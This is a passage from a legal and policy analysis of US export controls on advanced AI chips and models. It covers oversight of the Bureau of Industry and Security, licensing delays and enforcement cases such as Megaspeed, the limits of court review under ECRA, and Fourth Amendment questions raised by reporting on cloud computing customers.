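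The Bureau can also act against an American company without the usual review by other departments. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick temporarily imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most powerful AI models. According to S&P Global (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the controls and that no review was required.

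If Kessler is right, the four-department check on licensing does not cover some of the Bureau's most consequential decisions. An overseer would have needed access to any classified evidence of danger and specialists who could judge what the models could do. Letting it block the order would have been risky if the danger was urgent. It would have been safer to have the overseer review the order within a few weeks and report its findings to Anthropic and Congress.

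Even in ordinary licensing, the other departments may not see all the relevant information on each application. GAO has recommended giving them access to all of it, and Commerce told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further.

### Slow licenses

Licensing slowed sharply in 2025. In February, the Bureau put applications on hold and hoped to return to normal once political appointees were in place, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). By August, thousands of applications were stalled. Sources quoted in Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025) blamed turmoil at the agency, which had pushed out experts and lost staff through buyouts and resignations.

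Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Lutnick and Kessler on 29 July that the average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. She wrote that the Bureau processed 30,500 applications, about 20 percent fewer than its yearly average for 2019 to 2023. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, based on Bloomberg's reporting, puts the drop at about 25 percent and staff turnover at nearly 20 percent.

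An average of 62 days is still within the 90-day limit, but individual applications can stall for much longer. Warren cited reports that the Bureau was holding routine applications indefinitely. Kessler was insisting on examining nearly every application himself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, which also draws on Bloomberg.

Some of the delay has more defensible causes. Industry officials told Export Compliance Daily in early 2025 that the Bureau was already short of licensing officers because Biden-era chip rules had brought in a surge of applications. An official who suspects earlier reviews were too lax may also have good reason to read more of the files.

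Exporters complain that the delays send business to foreign competitors. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026) cites an August 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies trading with China. In the survey, 82 percent of the affected firms said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the delayed order. These firms want their licenses, so they have a reason to stress the competition, but the Bureau could check their claims product by product.

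Oversight could have helped here without questioning any security decision. The Bureau's portal records when each application arrives. An outside body with access to those records could count the applications past 90 days, excluding time when the clock had properly stopped, and publish the result. This work would require clerks more than chip experts. The body could not hire licensing officers or make Kessler delegate, but Congress would have had reliable figures much sooner. In July 2026, Warren was still asking whether the committees that settle disputes between departments were meeting regularly.

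### Licenses and money

The most disputed licenses of 2025 were for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with earlier controls on China. Nvidia announced on 14 July that the government had assured it of licenses. About two weeks later the government had issued none, according to sources quoted by Maritime Professional, with billions of dollars of orders at stake.

In August, President Trump said that Nvidia and its rival AMD would get their licenses and give the government 15 percent of the revenue from these sales to China. That month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 percent or more but had not published a regulation requiring it.

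ECRA forbids charging a fee in connection with a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Critics also argued that the payments gave the government a financial reason to approve sales it had restricted on security grounds. The administration argued in its defense that China should have some older American chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology.

When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to China, the government's share rose to 25 percent. The following month he put a 25 percent tariff on imports of a narrow class of advanced chips that includes the H200. The BIS rule issued the same week requires laboratory tests in the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan and bound for China has to enter the country first and incurs the tariff. This gave the government a published legal basis for collecting the money.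 It had yet to collect much, because as of 24 February 2026 Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

An overseer could have demanded the terms of the H20 arrangement and a legal opinion on the fee ban. Exposing the deal would not alone have changed much, since Trump announced it himself. Selling the chips was a policy choice that no overseer could overrule. The payment may have been illegal, but only a court, Congress, or an overseer with power to suspend a license could have stopped it.

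Warren also raised the question of private gain in her letter. In July 2026 the Bureau changed the status of the United Arab Emirates under the EAR, which she said gave G42, an Emirati AI company, access to advanced chips without a license. She noted that Emirati officials and entities had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures. She cited no evidence that the investments caused the decision, and the White House has repeatedly denied that the President or his family has conflicts of interest. Investigating the allegation would require access to records at the White House and in the family's businesses, but an overseer limited to the Commerce Department would see only the paperwork for the change.

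Officials can also grant a license in good faith based on bad information. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling. Warren and Banks (2026), a Democrat and a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, asked Lutnick to consider pausing all active licenses for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia. They also wanted him to investigate whether the Nvidia chief executive's remarks about smuggling had misled the officials who granted the company's China licenses, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). An overseer who could read both licensing and enforcement files could check whether the Bureau's licensing staff were relying on claims that its enforcement staff had reason to doubt.

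### Failures to enforce

The government answers criticism of weak enforcement by citing prosecutions and fines. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that they had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the current administration. They also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties in export cases compared with the Biden administration. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in the 12 months to May for illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China.

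The $252 million that Applied Materials agreed to pay in a February 2026 settlement over chipmaking equipment probably accounts for more than half of that total. Large fines show that the Bureau can punish a company it has caught, but they are little help in estimating how many AI chips still get past the controls.

The evidence on smuggled chips is patchy. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy hundreds of chips. Nanos and colleagues' estimate of 1.5 gigawatts' worth would be roughly a million chips. Either investigators can trace only a tiny part of the trade, or the larger estimate is too high, or both.

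By Warren's account, the Bureau also added no companies to the Entity List between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026, compared with 463 in 2022 and 465 in 2023. She cited one report that the Bureau had refused to list more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, and another that the Trump administration had blocked it from listing them. An overseer of the Bureau would have been far more useful if the Bureau itself had refused than if the administration had blocked it.

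The pause overlapped with a trade truce with China, under which the US also suspended the affiliates rule. If the President held back the listings to protect the truce, he made a policy choice. An overseer could have told Congress how many companies met the legal test but had not been listed, but could not have made him list them.

### The Megaspeed case

Johnson notes that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, made deals worth a reported $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* examined the company in October 2025. Nvidia responded that its staff had visited Megaspeed's sites several times and found no evidence of diversion.

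Commerce and Justice said in their joint statement that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and the Bureau's agents inspected the company with Singapore police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The department had announced no charges by early December 2026.

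*The New York Times* reported a more troubling version, summarized by Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the agents on the case to say that Kessler had given the company permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow the rules strictly, according to a Commerce official. Some officials thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work.

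The sequence doesn't prove that the email caused the pause. Prosecutors often take over promising criminal cases and may not want a second agency questioning the same witnesses. Kessler's reported reply was also the right one. But the agents had reported a possible breach of procedure to the official named in the email. They could have gone to Commerce's inspector general, but no outside body had a standing duty to receive such a report. An overseer would have needed only the emails and the case log to establish whether anyone had interfered, and would have had to leave the criminal investigation to prosecutors.

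There was also a dispute over adding Megaspeed to the Entity List. On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted to add the company for months (Reuters, *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed*, 2026). He said that "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, 2026).

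This is hard to reconcile with the listing procedure, since State, Defense and Treasury make up a majority of the End-User Review Committee whenever Treasury takes part. Perhaps nobody forced a vote, or Commerce delayed the result, or the cabinet secretaries' views never reached the officials who vote. Trump said Lutnick "might have delayed it", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

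Agents had already inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive in June 2025, so the company knew that it was under suspicion. That weakens one possible reason for Commerce to wait, which is that a listing can alert a suspect.

The Bureau filed the listing of Megaspeed and six other entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on 23 November 2026, ten days after Bessent spoke. The rule cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). The companies can therefore complain that the Bureau restricted them without proof, while its critics complain that it waited too long. An overseer would probably hear both complaints in the same case.

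The delay may have done less damage than the headlines suggest, because Nvidia had already cut off direct sales to the company if it kept to its June 2025 decision. A listing would mainly have stopped other suppliers and made it illegal to move the company's existing chips to a new user without a license. There are no public figures on how many chips the company bought elsewhere or passed on in the 17 months between the inspection and the listing.

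An overseer could have helped here without making the decision, if it had had the committee's records and the power to require a recorded vote and written reasons by a deadline. Congress was relying heavily on the press. After the October 2025 article, Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, wrote to Lutnick asking for an investigation of Megaspeed, but by Commerce's account one had been under way since 2024.

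## Can a company or customer challenge the Bureau in court?

A company can sue the Bureau over a refused license or its placement on the Entity List, but in most cases the court will consider only whether the Bureau plainly exceeded its legal powers, not whether it got its facts right. A customer named in another company's filing is worse off because it usually doesn't know there is anything to challenge.

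People who sue a federal agency normally rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The APA requires agencies to publish most rules in draft and consider public comments. It also lets people harmed by an agency's final decision challenge it in federal court. The judge reviews the agency's file and can set the decision aside if it breaks the law or is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance because the agency ignored important evidence or did not explain its reasons. A judge can also order an agency to act when it has delayed a decision too long. A challenger who wins usually gets a new decision from the same agency, which may reach the same result with better reasons.

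The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) removes nearly all of the usual rights to challenge an agency in court. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking, formal hearings and court review do not apply to "functions exercised under" the export-control part of ECRA. A chipmaker whose application has sat for nine months therefore can't bring the usual suit for delay, and a company on the Entity List can't make the Bureau defend its evidence in court.

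The law makes two exceptions, both for penalties. A company is entitled to a formal hearing before the Bureau fines it for an export violation. A separate part of ECRA, which forbids American companies to join certain foreign boycotts, provides for both a hearing and court review when the Bureau penalizes a company under that part.

### Where the exemption came from

Congress created the first comprehensive peacetime export controls in 1949 and exempted them from court review. In *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979* (about 1990), Cordell traces the exemption partly to a view that courts should stay out of foreign policy. On this view, presidents can act quickly and have diplomats and spies to advise them, while judges have no special knowledge of which countries are dangerous. Officials also worried that lawsuits would take up their time.

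Section 13 of the Export Administration Act of 1979 kept the exemption in almost the words ECRA uses now. But the older law, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, eventually gave companies more than § 4821 does. It said Congress wanted the public to comment on export rules before they took effect, where practicable. After amendments in 1985, an applicant refused a license could ask an administrative law judge, a hearing officer within the executive branch, whether the product was on the control list. In 1988 Congress let companies appeal to a federal court when the government penalized them or cut off their exports by emergency order.

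Exporters could also sue to make Commerce decide an overdue application. Cordell points out that such suits were of limited use because Commerce could respond by refusing the license. A suit might still have helped some exporters whose applications stalled in 2025, since a refusal lets a company stop waiting and use the Bureau's internal appeal. Section 4821 has no exception for delay.

### What a company can still argue

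The Constitution still applies, but it seldom helps an exporter. Cordell notes that nobody has a general constitutional right to trade abroad and that rules about selling goods rarely affect personal liberties. Arguments about privacy and speech fit customer reporting better than chip sales.

Companies with property in the United States have a better chance. President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its Oregon wind farms on security grounds. In 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. A company operating a data center in Johor, with no property in the United States, would find it hard to make the same claim.

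Teter (2026) considers two other constitutional arguments in *Out of Control*, a law-journal comment on American controls over foreign-made goods. A company could claim that ECRA gives the executive branch lawmaking power without any real limit, but courts rarely strike down a law for that reason. An American company that suffered very heavy losses could claim that the government had in effect taken its property. If it won, it would get compensation, but the rule would stay in place.

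A company that faces a penalty has more procedural rights but often gives them up in a settlement. The Bureau accused FedEx of shipping goods without the required licenses, including aircraft parts to a French company on the Entity List. FedEx settled one set of charges for $370,000 and another for $500,000, and both times it gave up the right to challenge the charges in court, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). Settling makes sense for a company that needs the Bureau's goodwill for its next shipment, but as a result judges seldom examine how the Bureau uses its powers.

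Teter says the decisions a court can review include civil penalties and suspensions of export rights. But the clause Teter quotes in support comes from the part of ECRA on boycotts, so it is less clear how much review a chip exporter would get.

The remaining route is ultra vires ("beyond the powers") review. It is older than the APA and rests on the idea that when Congress limits an agency's powers, it expects courts to enforce the limit. An exporter named Dart won this way in 1988. Commerce had accused him of sending restricted machinery to Czechoslovakia without a license, and an administrative law judge dismissed the charges. A senior Commerce official reversed that ruling, fined Dart $150,000 and barred him from exporting for 15 years. But the 1979 Act allowed the official only to "affirm, modify, or vacate" the judge's decision. The D.C. Circuit held that reversing it was none of these,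 so the official had no power to do it.

### Why Changji Esquel lost

Few cases depend on a limit as clear as the one in Dart's. Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region, brought the leading challenge to an Entity List decision. In July 2020, Commerce listed it and ten other Chinese companies for alleged abuses of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Commerce said Changji used forced labor. The company denied it, asked Commerce to reconsider, and sued in 2021 while still on the list.

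The company asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would lift the restrictions while the case continued. To get one it had to show that it would probably win. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) sets out three requirements for an ultra vires claim:

- Congress has not expressly ruled out this kind of review.
- The company has no other way to bring its claim.
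- The agency has plainly exceeded its powers and broken a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

Cases under ECRA usually depend on the last requirement. Changji argued that the section of ECRA creating the list refers to specific dangers: weapons proliferation, terrorism, military programs that pose a threat, and attacks on critical infrastructure. ECRA mentions human rights elsewhere, in a broader statement of what export controls are for. The company therefore argued that Congress had allowed Commerce to list companies only for the specified threats, which did not include forced labor.

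The court disagreed because ECRA also lets the Secretary of Commerce take "any other action" necessary to carry out the law, unless some other law prohibits it. Protecting human rights is one of ECRA's stated purposes, and nothing in it forbids listing companies for abuses. Changji's lawyers had conceded that Commerce could probably create a separate list of human-rights abusers. The court added that judges owe the executive branch extra deference on foreign affairs.

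Changji also relied on the Bureau's own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" before the committee lists a company. Commerce had announced its conclusion about forced labor but had not published facts to support it. The court doubted that breaking a regulation could ever count as ultra vires. The judges said that even if it could, they could not use ultra vires review to assess the evidence or the explanation, because that would restore the review Congress had removed.

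That part of the ruling matters most for the chip rules. Suppose the Bureau lists a cloud company in Singapore because it has confused the company's owner with someone of the same name. The mistake could ruin the business, but because it is a mistake of fact, the company could not win in court by proving it and would have to persuade the committee that listed it.

Teter argues that *Changji Esquel* misread the law and that other courts should not extend it to economic policy. The government suspended the affiliates rule in return for a Chinese concession on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics. Teter takes this as a sign that the government wanted an economic bargain. ECRA states that controls the US imposes alone "should be limited" to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests. These arguments would be useful under the APA, where a judge can ask whether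 an agency's stated reason was the real one. They are much weaker in an ultra vires case, since "should" is hardly a clear command and a bad motive doesn't show that the Bureau lacked the power.

ECRA's ban on license fees is a more promising basis for a claim because it is a specific prohibition. But the 15 percent payments on chip sales to China most directly affected Nvidia and AMD, which wanted the licenses. A competitor would first have to show that the payments had harmed it.

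### Evidence that only the judge can see

Some companies that get into court will not see all the evidence against them. Under BIS's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020), the government may give classified material to the judge in private, without showing it to the company or its lawyers. The rule covers any decision under the EAR that rests even partly on such material, including a license denial or an Entity List decision. The rule does not create a right to go to court.

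The rule has a good reason, which is to protect intelligence methods. If an intercepted phone call shows that a Malaysian company is passing chips to a Chinese military laboratory, showing the company the transcript would reveal how the government got the evidence. But a judge who has heard only the government's account may not know that the person on the call left the company a year earlier. The rule doesn't require an unclassified summary for the company or provide a security-cleared lawyer to argue its side. The surveillance court, by contrast, can at least appoint an outside adviser.

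### Why the choice of statute matters

IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind the cloud customer rule, has no exemption like ECRA's, so the APA's provisions on court review remain in place. Since 2001, however, IEEPA has allowed the government to show judges classified evidence in private.

In a 1984 case, Commerce had refused Nuclear Pacific a license to sell radiation-shielding windows to nuclear power plants in India. The 1979 Act had lapsed at the time, and President Reagan was using IEEPA to keep the same export regulations in force. Commerce argued that the Act's exemption from ordinary court review still protected its decision. A federal judge in Washington State disagreed and let the company challenge the refusal, while promising to respect the government's policy choices.

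The same distinction applies to the current rules and proposals:

| Measure | Legal basis | Ordinary APA suit? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer rule | IEEPA | Yes, if Commerce makes it final |
| Lists of remote users in H200 applications | ECRA | No |
| Remote access rule, including its recurring reports | ECRA | No |
| Future rules under the Remote Access Security Act | ECRA, as the bill would amend it | No, unless Congress adds an exception |

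An American cloud provider could therefore ask a court to strike down a final customer rule because Commerce ignored the provider's comments on cost, or because IEEPA doesn't authorize such broad identity checks. A data center in Malaysia could not make similar arguments against the remote access rule. If Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act, Commerce could move some controls on cloud customers from IEEPA to ECRA and avoid ordinary court review, which members who support the bill for security reasons may not have intended.

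The Bureau's rules often cite both ECRA and IEEPA. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, for example, lists both as authority for the part of the EAR that defines the regulations' scope. A challenger could argue that citing IEEPA opens the rule to an APA suit. That argument will probably fail where ECRA alone gives the Bureau the power it used, because the exemption covers functions exercised under ECRA. The references to IEEPA are largely left over from the years when presidents used it to keep the regulations in force.

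A company might also object that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule, as BIS says they did. This is awkward for the government, but ECRA gives powers to the President as well as the Secretary of Commerce, and Commerce did issue the rule. The arrangement does not seem to have broken any clear prohibition.

Even where the APA applies, a company may lose. Agencies can skip public comment on rules that involve foreign affairs, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. The APA doesn't cover the President, so a company can't use it to challenge an order the President issues personally.

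### Does the end of deference help?

For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law it administered, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what the law means.

Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, argues that the Loper Bright ruling could lead courts to examine the Entity List more closely, because the Bureau relies on the vague phrase "national security" and often gives little explanation. Moloney still expects courts to uphold most listings, but wants the committee to protect itself by publishing facts, citing the part of ECRA it relies on and reporting to Congress every year. The committee is supposed to vote on a removal request within 30 days after its chair circulates it. Hefei Bitland, a Chinese technology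 company that Commerce listed on the same day as Changji Esquel, was on the list for four years.

These reforms are sensible, but *Loper Bright* probably does little for a company challenging the Bureau under ECRA. The Supreme Court based that decision on the section of the APA that tells a reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law", which is one of the sections § 4821 makes inapplicable. In the FedEx case, the D.C. Circuit had already held that a company bringing an ultra vires claim must show more than an ordinary mistake in reading the law. The Supreme Court took a similarly strict view of such claims in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* in 2025, comparing them to a desperate long pass in football.

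*Loper Bright* may even have widened the gap between APA and ECRA cases. A company suing under the APA can now win by showing that its reading of the law is better than the agency's, but under ECRA it must still show that the Bureau's reading is plainly wrong. *Loper Bright* does help challengers in IEEPA cases. In November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, an appeals court in New Orleans ruled that the Treasury could not use IEEPA to sanction certain self-running software behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments. The judges interpreted "property" in the law for themselves and decided that the software didn't qualify. Cloud providers could use the same approach to dispute how far IEEPA reaches into their customer records.

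*Loper Bright* could still have some indirect influence. The court in *Changji Esquel* supported its reading of ECRA partly by noting that the company's argument would have been weak even under *Chevron*. Another court might now give that comparison less weight. Teter, writing in the summer of 2026, found only one D.C. Circuit ruling on an ultra vires claim against an Entity List decision and no similar case in any other circuit, which leaves room for disagreement.

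Companies can more fully challenge their place on another blacklist, the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, because the law behind it has no exemption like ECRA's. The drone maker DJI sued over its listing, arguing that the evidence was inadequate, the explanation poor and the process unfair. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (August 2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld part of the ruling against DJI, reversed part and sent the case back to the lower court. DJI got judges to consider its objections to the evidence, which Changji could not do.

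### Should Congress restore ordinary review?

In June 1990 the House passed a bill that would have opened most export-control decisions to APA review, but not discretionary judgments about which products belonged on the control list. The Senate committee's version kept the exemption, and the administration of President George H. W. Bush opposed the House provision. Congress passed a final export bill later that year, but Bush did not sign it and it did not become law.

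The division in the House bill still makes sense. Judges are badly placed to decide whether a chip with a TPP of 20,000 is too dangerous to sell to China. But they often decide whether an agency had evidence for a factual claim, answered a company's main objection, missed a deadline or charged a forbidden fee, and they can do so without setting foreign policy.

Judicial review would also affect decisions that nobody challenged, because officials who expect a judge to read the file have a reason to write down why they acted. Cordell makes this point in response to the fear that review would bring a flood of lawsuits, and adds that litigation is expensive and that courts turn away people who haven't first used an agency's own procedures. A flood does seem unlikely, since Pinkert and Blanford (2001), in *Judicial Review of Export Control Determinations*, found that companies had taken only a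 handful of cases to the D.C. Circuit under the old law.

The most likely plaintiffs would be foreign companies on the Entity List, which have already lost most of their access to American goods. A large chipmaker would probably hesitate, because it will need more licenses from the same officials. The companies that sue would therefore not always be the ones the Bureau had treated worst.

The best argument against fuller review is that a lawsuit takes much longer than buying and shipping chips. Two years passed between Changji's listing and the appeal ruling on its request for a temporary order. If a judge suspended the listing of a company that was diverting chips, the company could buy more during the case, and those chips would be hard to recover. Pinkert and Blanford also warn that lawsuits could make policy less flexible, although they were discussing a proposal for review of how officials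 classify products.

Courts can sometimes act quickly, however. In January 2021 the Defense Department put the phone maker Xiaomi on an earlier list of Chinese military companies. Within two months, a federal judge reviewed the department's claim of a security threat, found the evidence thin, and blocked the decision. The department soon removed Xiaomi from the list.

Congress could reduce the danger of delay by keeping most restrictions in force until a case ends and setting short deadlines. An innocent company would still lose sales in the meantime, but it would have a realistic chance of clearing its name. Congress could also send the cases to the Court of International Trade in New York, as a group of trade lawyers proposed in 1994. Pinkert and Blanford note that the court's judges already handle trade disputes that involve foreign policy and confidential business information.

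A more modest option would be to let courts review only Entity List decisions and long delays. These are the cases where the Bureau can do serious harm without giving a company a proper answer, and a judge could help without deciding which chips to control.

None of this would help the laboratory in Wuhan on a cloud company's client list much, because the laboratory can't sue over a report it doesn't know about.

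Suspecting that a report exists is probably not enough either. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged Section 702 surveillance because they often spoke to foreigners whom the government was likely to monitor. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the challengers could not show that the government had collected their messages or was about to, which the program's secrecy made harder to prove.

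Even if someone leaked the list to the laboratory, it would face another obstacle. The APA generally allows suits only over final decisions with legal consequences, and the Bureau's receipt of a name is unlikely to count as one. If the Bureau later refused the license, the exporter would get the refusal letter. The laboratory might lose access to computing power without learning that the reason was a mistake about its ownership.

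The cloud company knows what it handed over, and if a cloud customer rule became final, an American provider could challenge the reporting duty itself. But it has little reason to challenge the government over one customer, particularly if it wants more chips. Congress could require the Bureau to notify customers after a delay, except where notice would damage an investigation. Some customers could then correct mistakes or go to court. For the rest, someone with access to the Bureau's files would have to look for errors without waiting for a complaint.

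## Does the Constitution require outside approval of cloud reporting?

The Constitution mostly doesn't require outside approval of cloud reporting. The government probably doesn't need a judge's approval to make a cloud provider report who its customers are and how much computing power they use. It would normally need a warrant to inspect an American customer's code, data or models. The cloud customer rule mainly concerns foreign customers abroad, who have almost no constitutional protection of their own.

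The main constitutional limit is the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches of "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Since 1967 the Supreme Court has held that officials conduct a search when they intrude on something a person tries to keep private, if society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable. Officials usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a judge issues one only on probable cause and for a specified search. The amendment doesn't require anyone's approval when officials aren't conducting a search.

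Courts treat a cloud customer's identity, usage records and stored content differently. Suppose a medical start-up in Boston rents 500 chips for 30 days to train a model on patients' scans. The provider has the company's name, address and card number. Its usage log shows 500 chips running for 720 hours, or 360,000 chip-hours. The content on its servers includes the scans, the code and the finished model.

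### Names, payments and the bank cases

The cloud proposals borrow from bank reporting. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that required banks, without a judge's approval, to keep copies of customers' checks and report large cash transactions to the Treasury. Two justices in the majority warned that significantly extending the reporting would raise difficult constitutional questions, because people's finances reveal a great deal about their lives.

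In *United States v. Miller* (1976), banks had given investigators the checks and deposit slips of a man accused of running an illegal whiskey still. The Supreme Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in these records because he had voluntarily shared them with the banks and took the risk that the banks would pass them on. In 1979 the Court applied the same reasoning, which lawyers call the third-party doctrine, to the phone numbers a person dials.

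The doctrine easily covers the start-up's name and card number, because the start-up supplied them to open an account and the provider uses them for billing. Miller's banks kept copies of his records partly because federal law required it, and the Court did not think that changed the result. This weakens the objection a customer could raise that a cloud rule would make providers collect more than they need, such as the names of a company's real owners.

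### What Chatrie changed

The Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained records of the cell towers that a robbery suspect's phone connected to over seven days. The Court called this a search even though phone companies held the records. A record of someone's movements is far more revealing than a checkbook. People also hardly choose to share it, because phones generate it constantly and modern life is difficult without one. The majority said it was not considering collection for foreign affairs or national security, and the government would probably say a cloud rule serves those purposes.

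In June 2026 the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, which arose from the robbery of a credit union in Virginia. Police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to search its stored location records for phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of those, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service. Six justices held that the police had conducted a search. The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was adequate.

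Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, rejected the idea that people give up their privacy whenever they opt in to a service. She also compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are stored on Google's servers. The case wasn't about documents, so the comparison doesn't bind lower courts, but it suggests how a majority would treat a cloud customer's stored files.

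The bank cases are still good law, however, because the majority distinguished bank records from location data and did not overrule *Miller*. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that Amazon purchases and Venmo payments still fall within the third-party doctrine, though he doubted that the distinction would last. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result on other grounds, asked whether the majority meant to give the doctrine a "quiet burial". Until the Court expressly overrules *Miller*, lower courts will have to follow it on billing details.

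### How revealing are usage figures?

Lisa Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, applies these rules to reports on AI computing. By its reasoning, the start-up's 360,000 chip-hours are like dialed phone numbers. The provider records them to run its business, and they don't show what the customer was computing, so the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect them. The article came out before *Chatrie*, but the ruling does little to weaken this point, because few people need to rent hundreds of chips to take part in modern life.

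The argument is weaker for very detailed logs. In 2018 a federal appeals court in Chicago held that the city of Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search by collecting data on homes' electricity use at 15-minute intervals, because the data could show when people were at home and what they were doing. A minute-by-minute log of a chip cluster might similarly show when a company restarted a failed run or changed the design of its model.

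The judges still let Naperville collect the readings without warrants, because the city used them to run the electricity supply and not to prosecute anyone. They said the answer might change if the city took readings more often or made them easier for the police to obtain. Commerce would therefore take less legal risk by asking for one total per training run, which is all it needs to check whether the run crossed a threshold.

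### When the provider objects

A provider has Fourth Amendment rights in its own business records, even where its customers have none. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered an ordinance that made hotels record their guests' details and show the register to police on demand. Owners who refused faced up to six months in jail. The Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. The legal website SCOTUSblog expected that many other government inspection programs would need re-examining as a result.

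The required review is modest. Hotels must still keep the registers, and police can still see them with the owner's consent or an administrative warrant, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides City of Los Angeles v. Patel*. According to the legal news site JD Supra, an officer who is refused can issue an administrative subpoena on the spot, which the owner can then contest. Most owners probably won't, and guests benefit only if the hotel does.

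There is also an exception for closely regulated industries. The digital-rights group EFF noted that the Court had recognized only four such industries in 45 years: selling alcohol, selling guns, mining and running junkyards. The majority declined to add hotels because they posed no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015). The government could argue that advanced chips do pose such a risk, and exporters already work under detailed licensing rules. It would have more trouble making that case for general cloud services, which also host shops' websites and family photographs.

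*Patel* applies most clearly when agents arrive and ask for a provider's files. If the Bureau issues a subpoena for export records and the company resists, a federal court decides whether to enforce it, which satisfies the ruling. A fine for refusing an informal request would be much harder to defend if the company had no chance to go to a neutral reviewer first.

It is less certain whether the ruling covers a standing duty to report. *Shultz* suggests it does not. But in January 2019 a federal judge in New York relied on *Patel* to block an ordinance that would have required Airbnb and a competitor to give the city data on their hosts every month. The judge objected to the scale of the demand, which included hosts the city had no reason to suspect.

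A monthly report on every foreign cloud customer would invite the same objection, but a report on each very large training run is much narrower. A provider could also challenge a final IEEPA rule in court before its first report was due, which would give it some of the advance review that the hotel owners lacked.

### Opening the customer's files

Lu argues that the Fourth Amendment does protect the start-up's scans, code and model, especially if it has encrypted them. Lu compares encrypting a file to locking a briefcase, since both show that the owner expects privacy. The law professor Orin Kerr has objected that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which doesn't stop the police from reading a letter they have lawfully obtained. Lu answers that anyone can learn a language, while good encryption shuts out everyone without the key.

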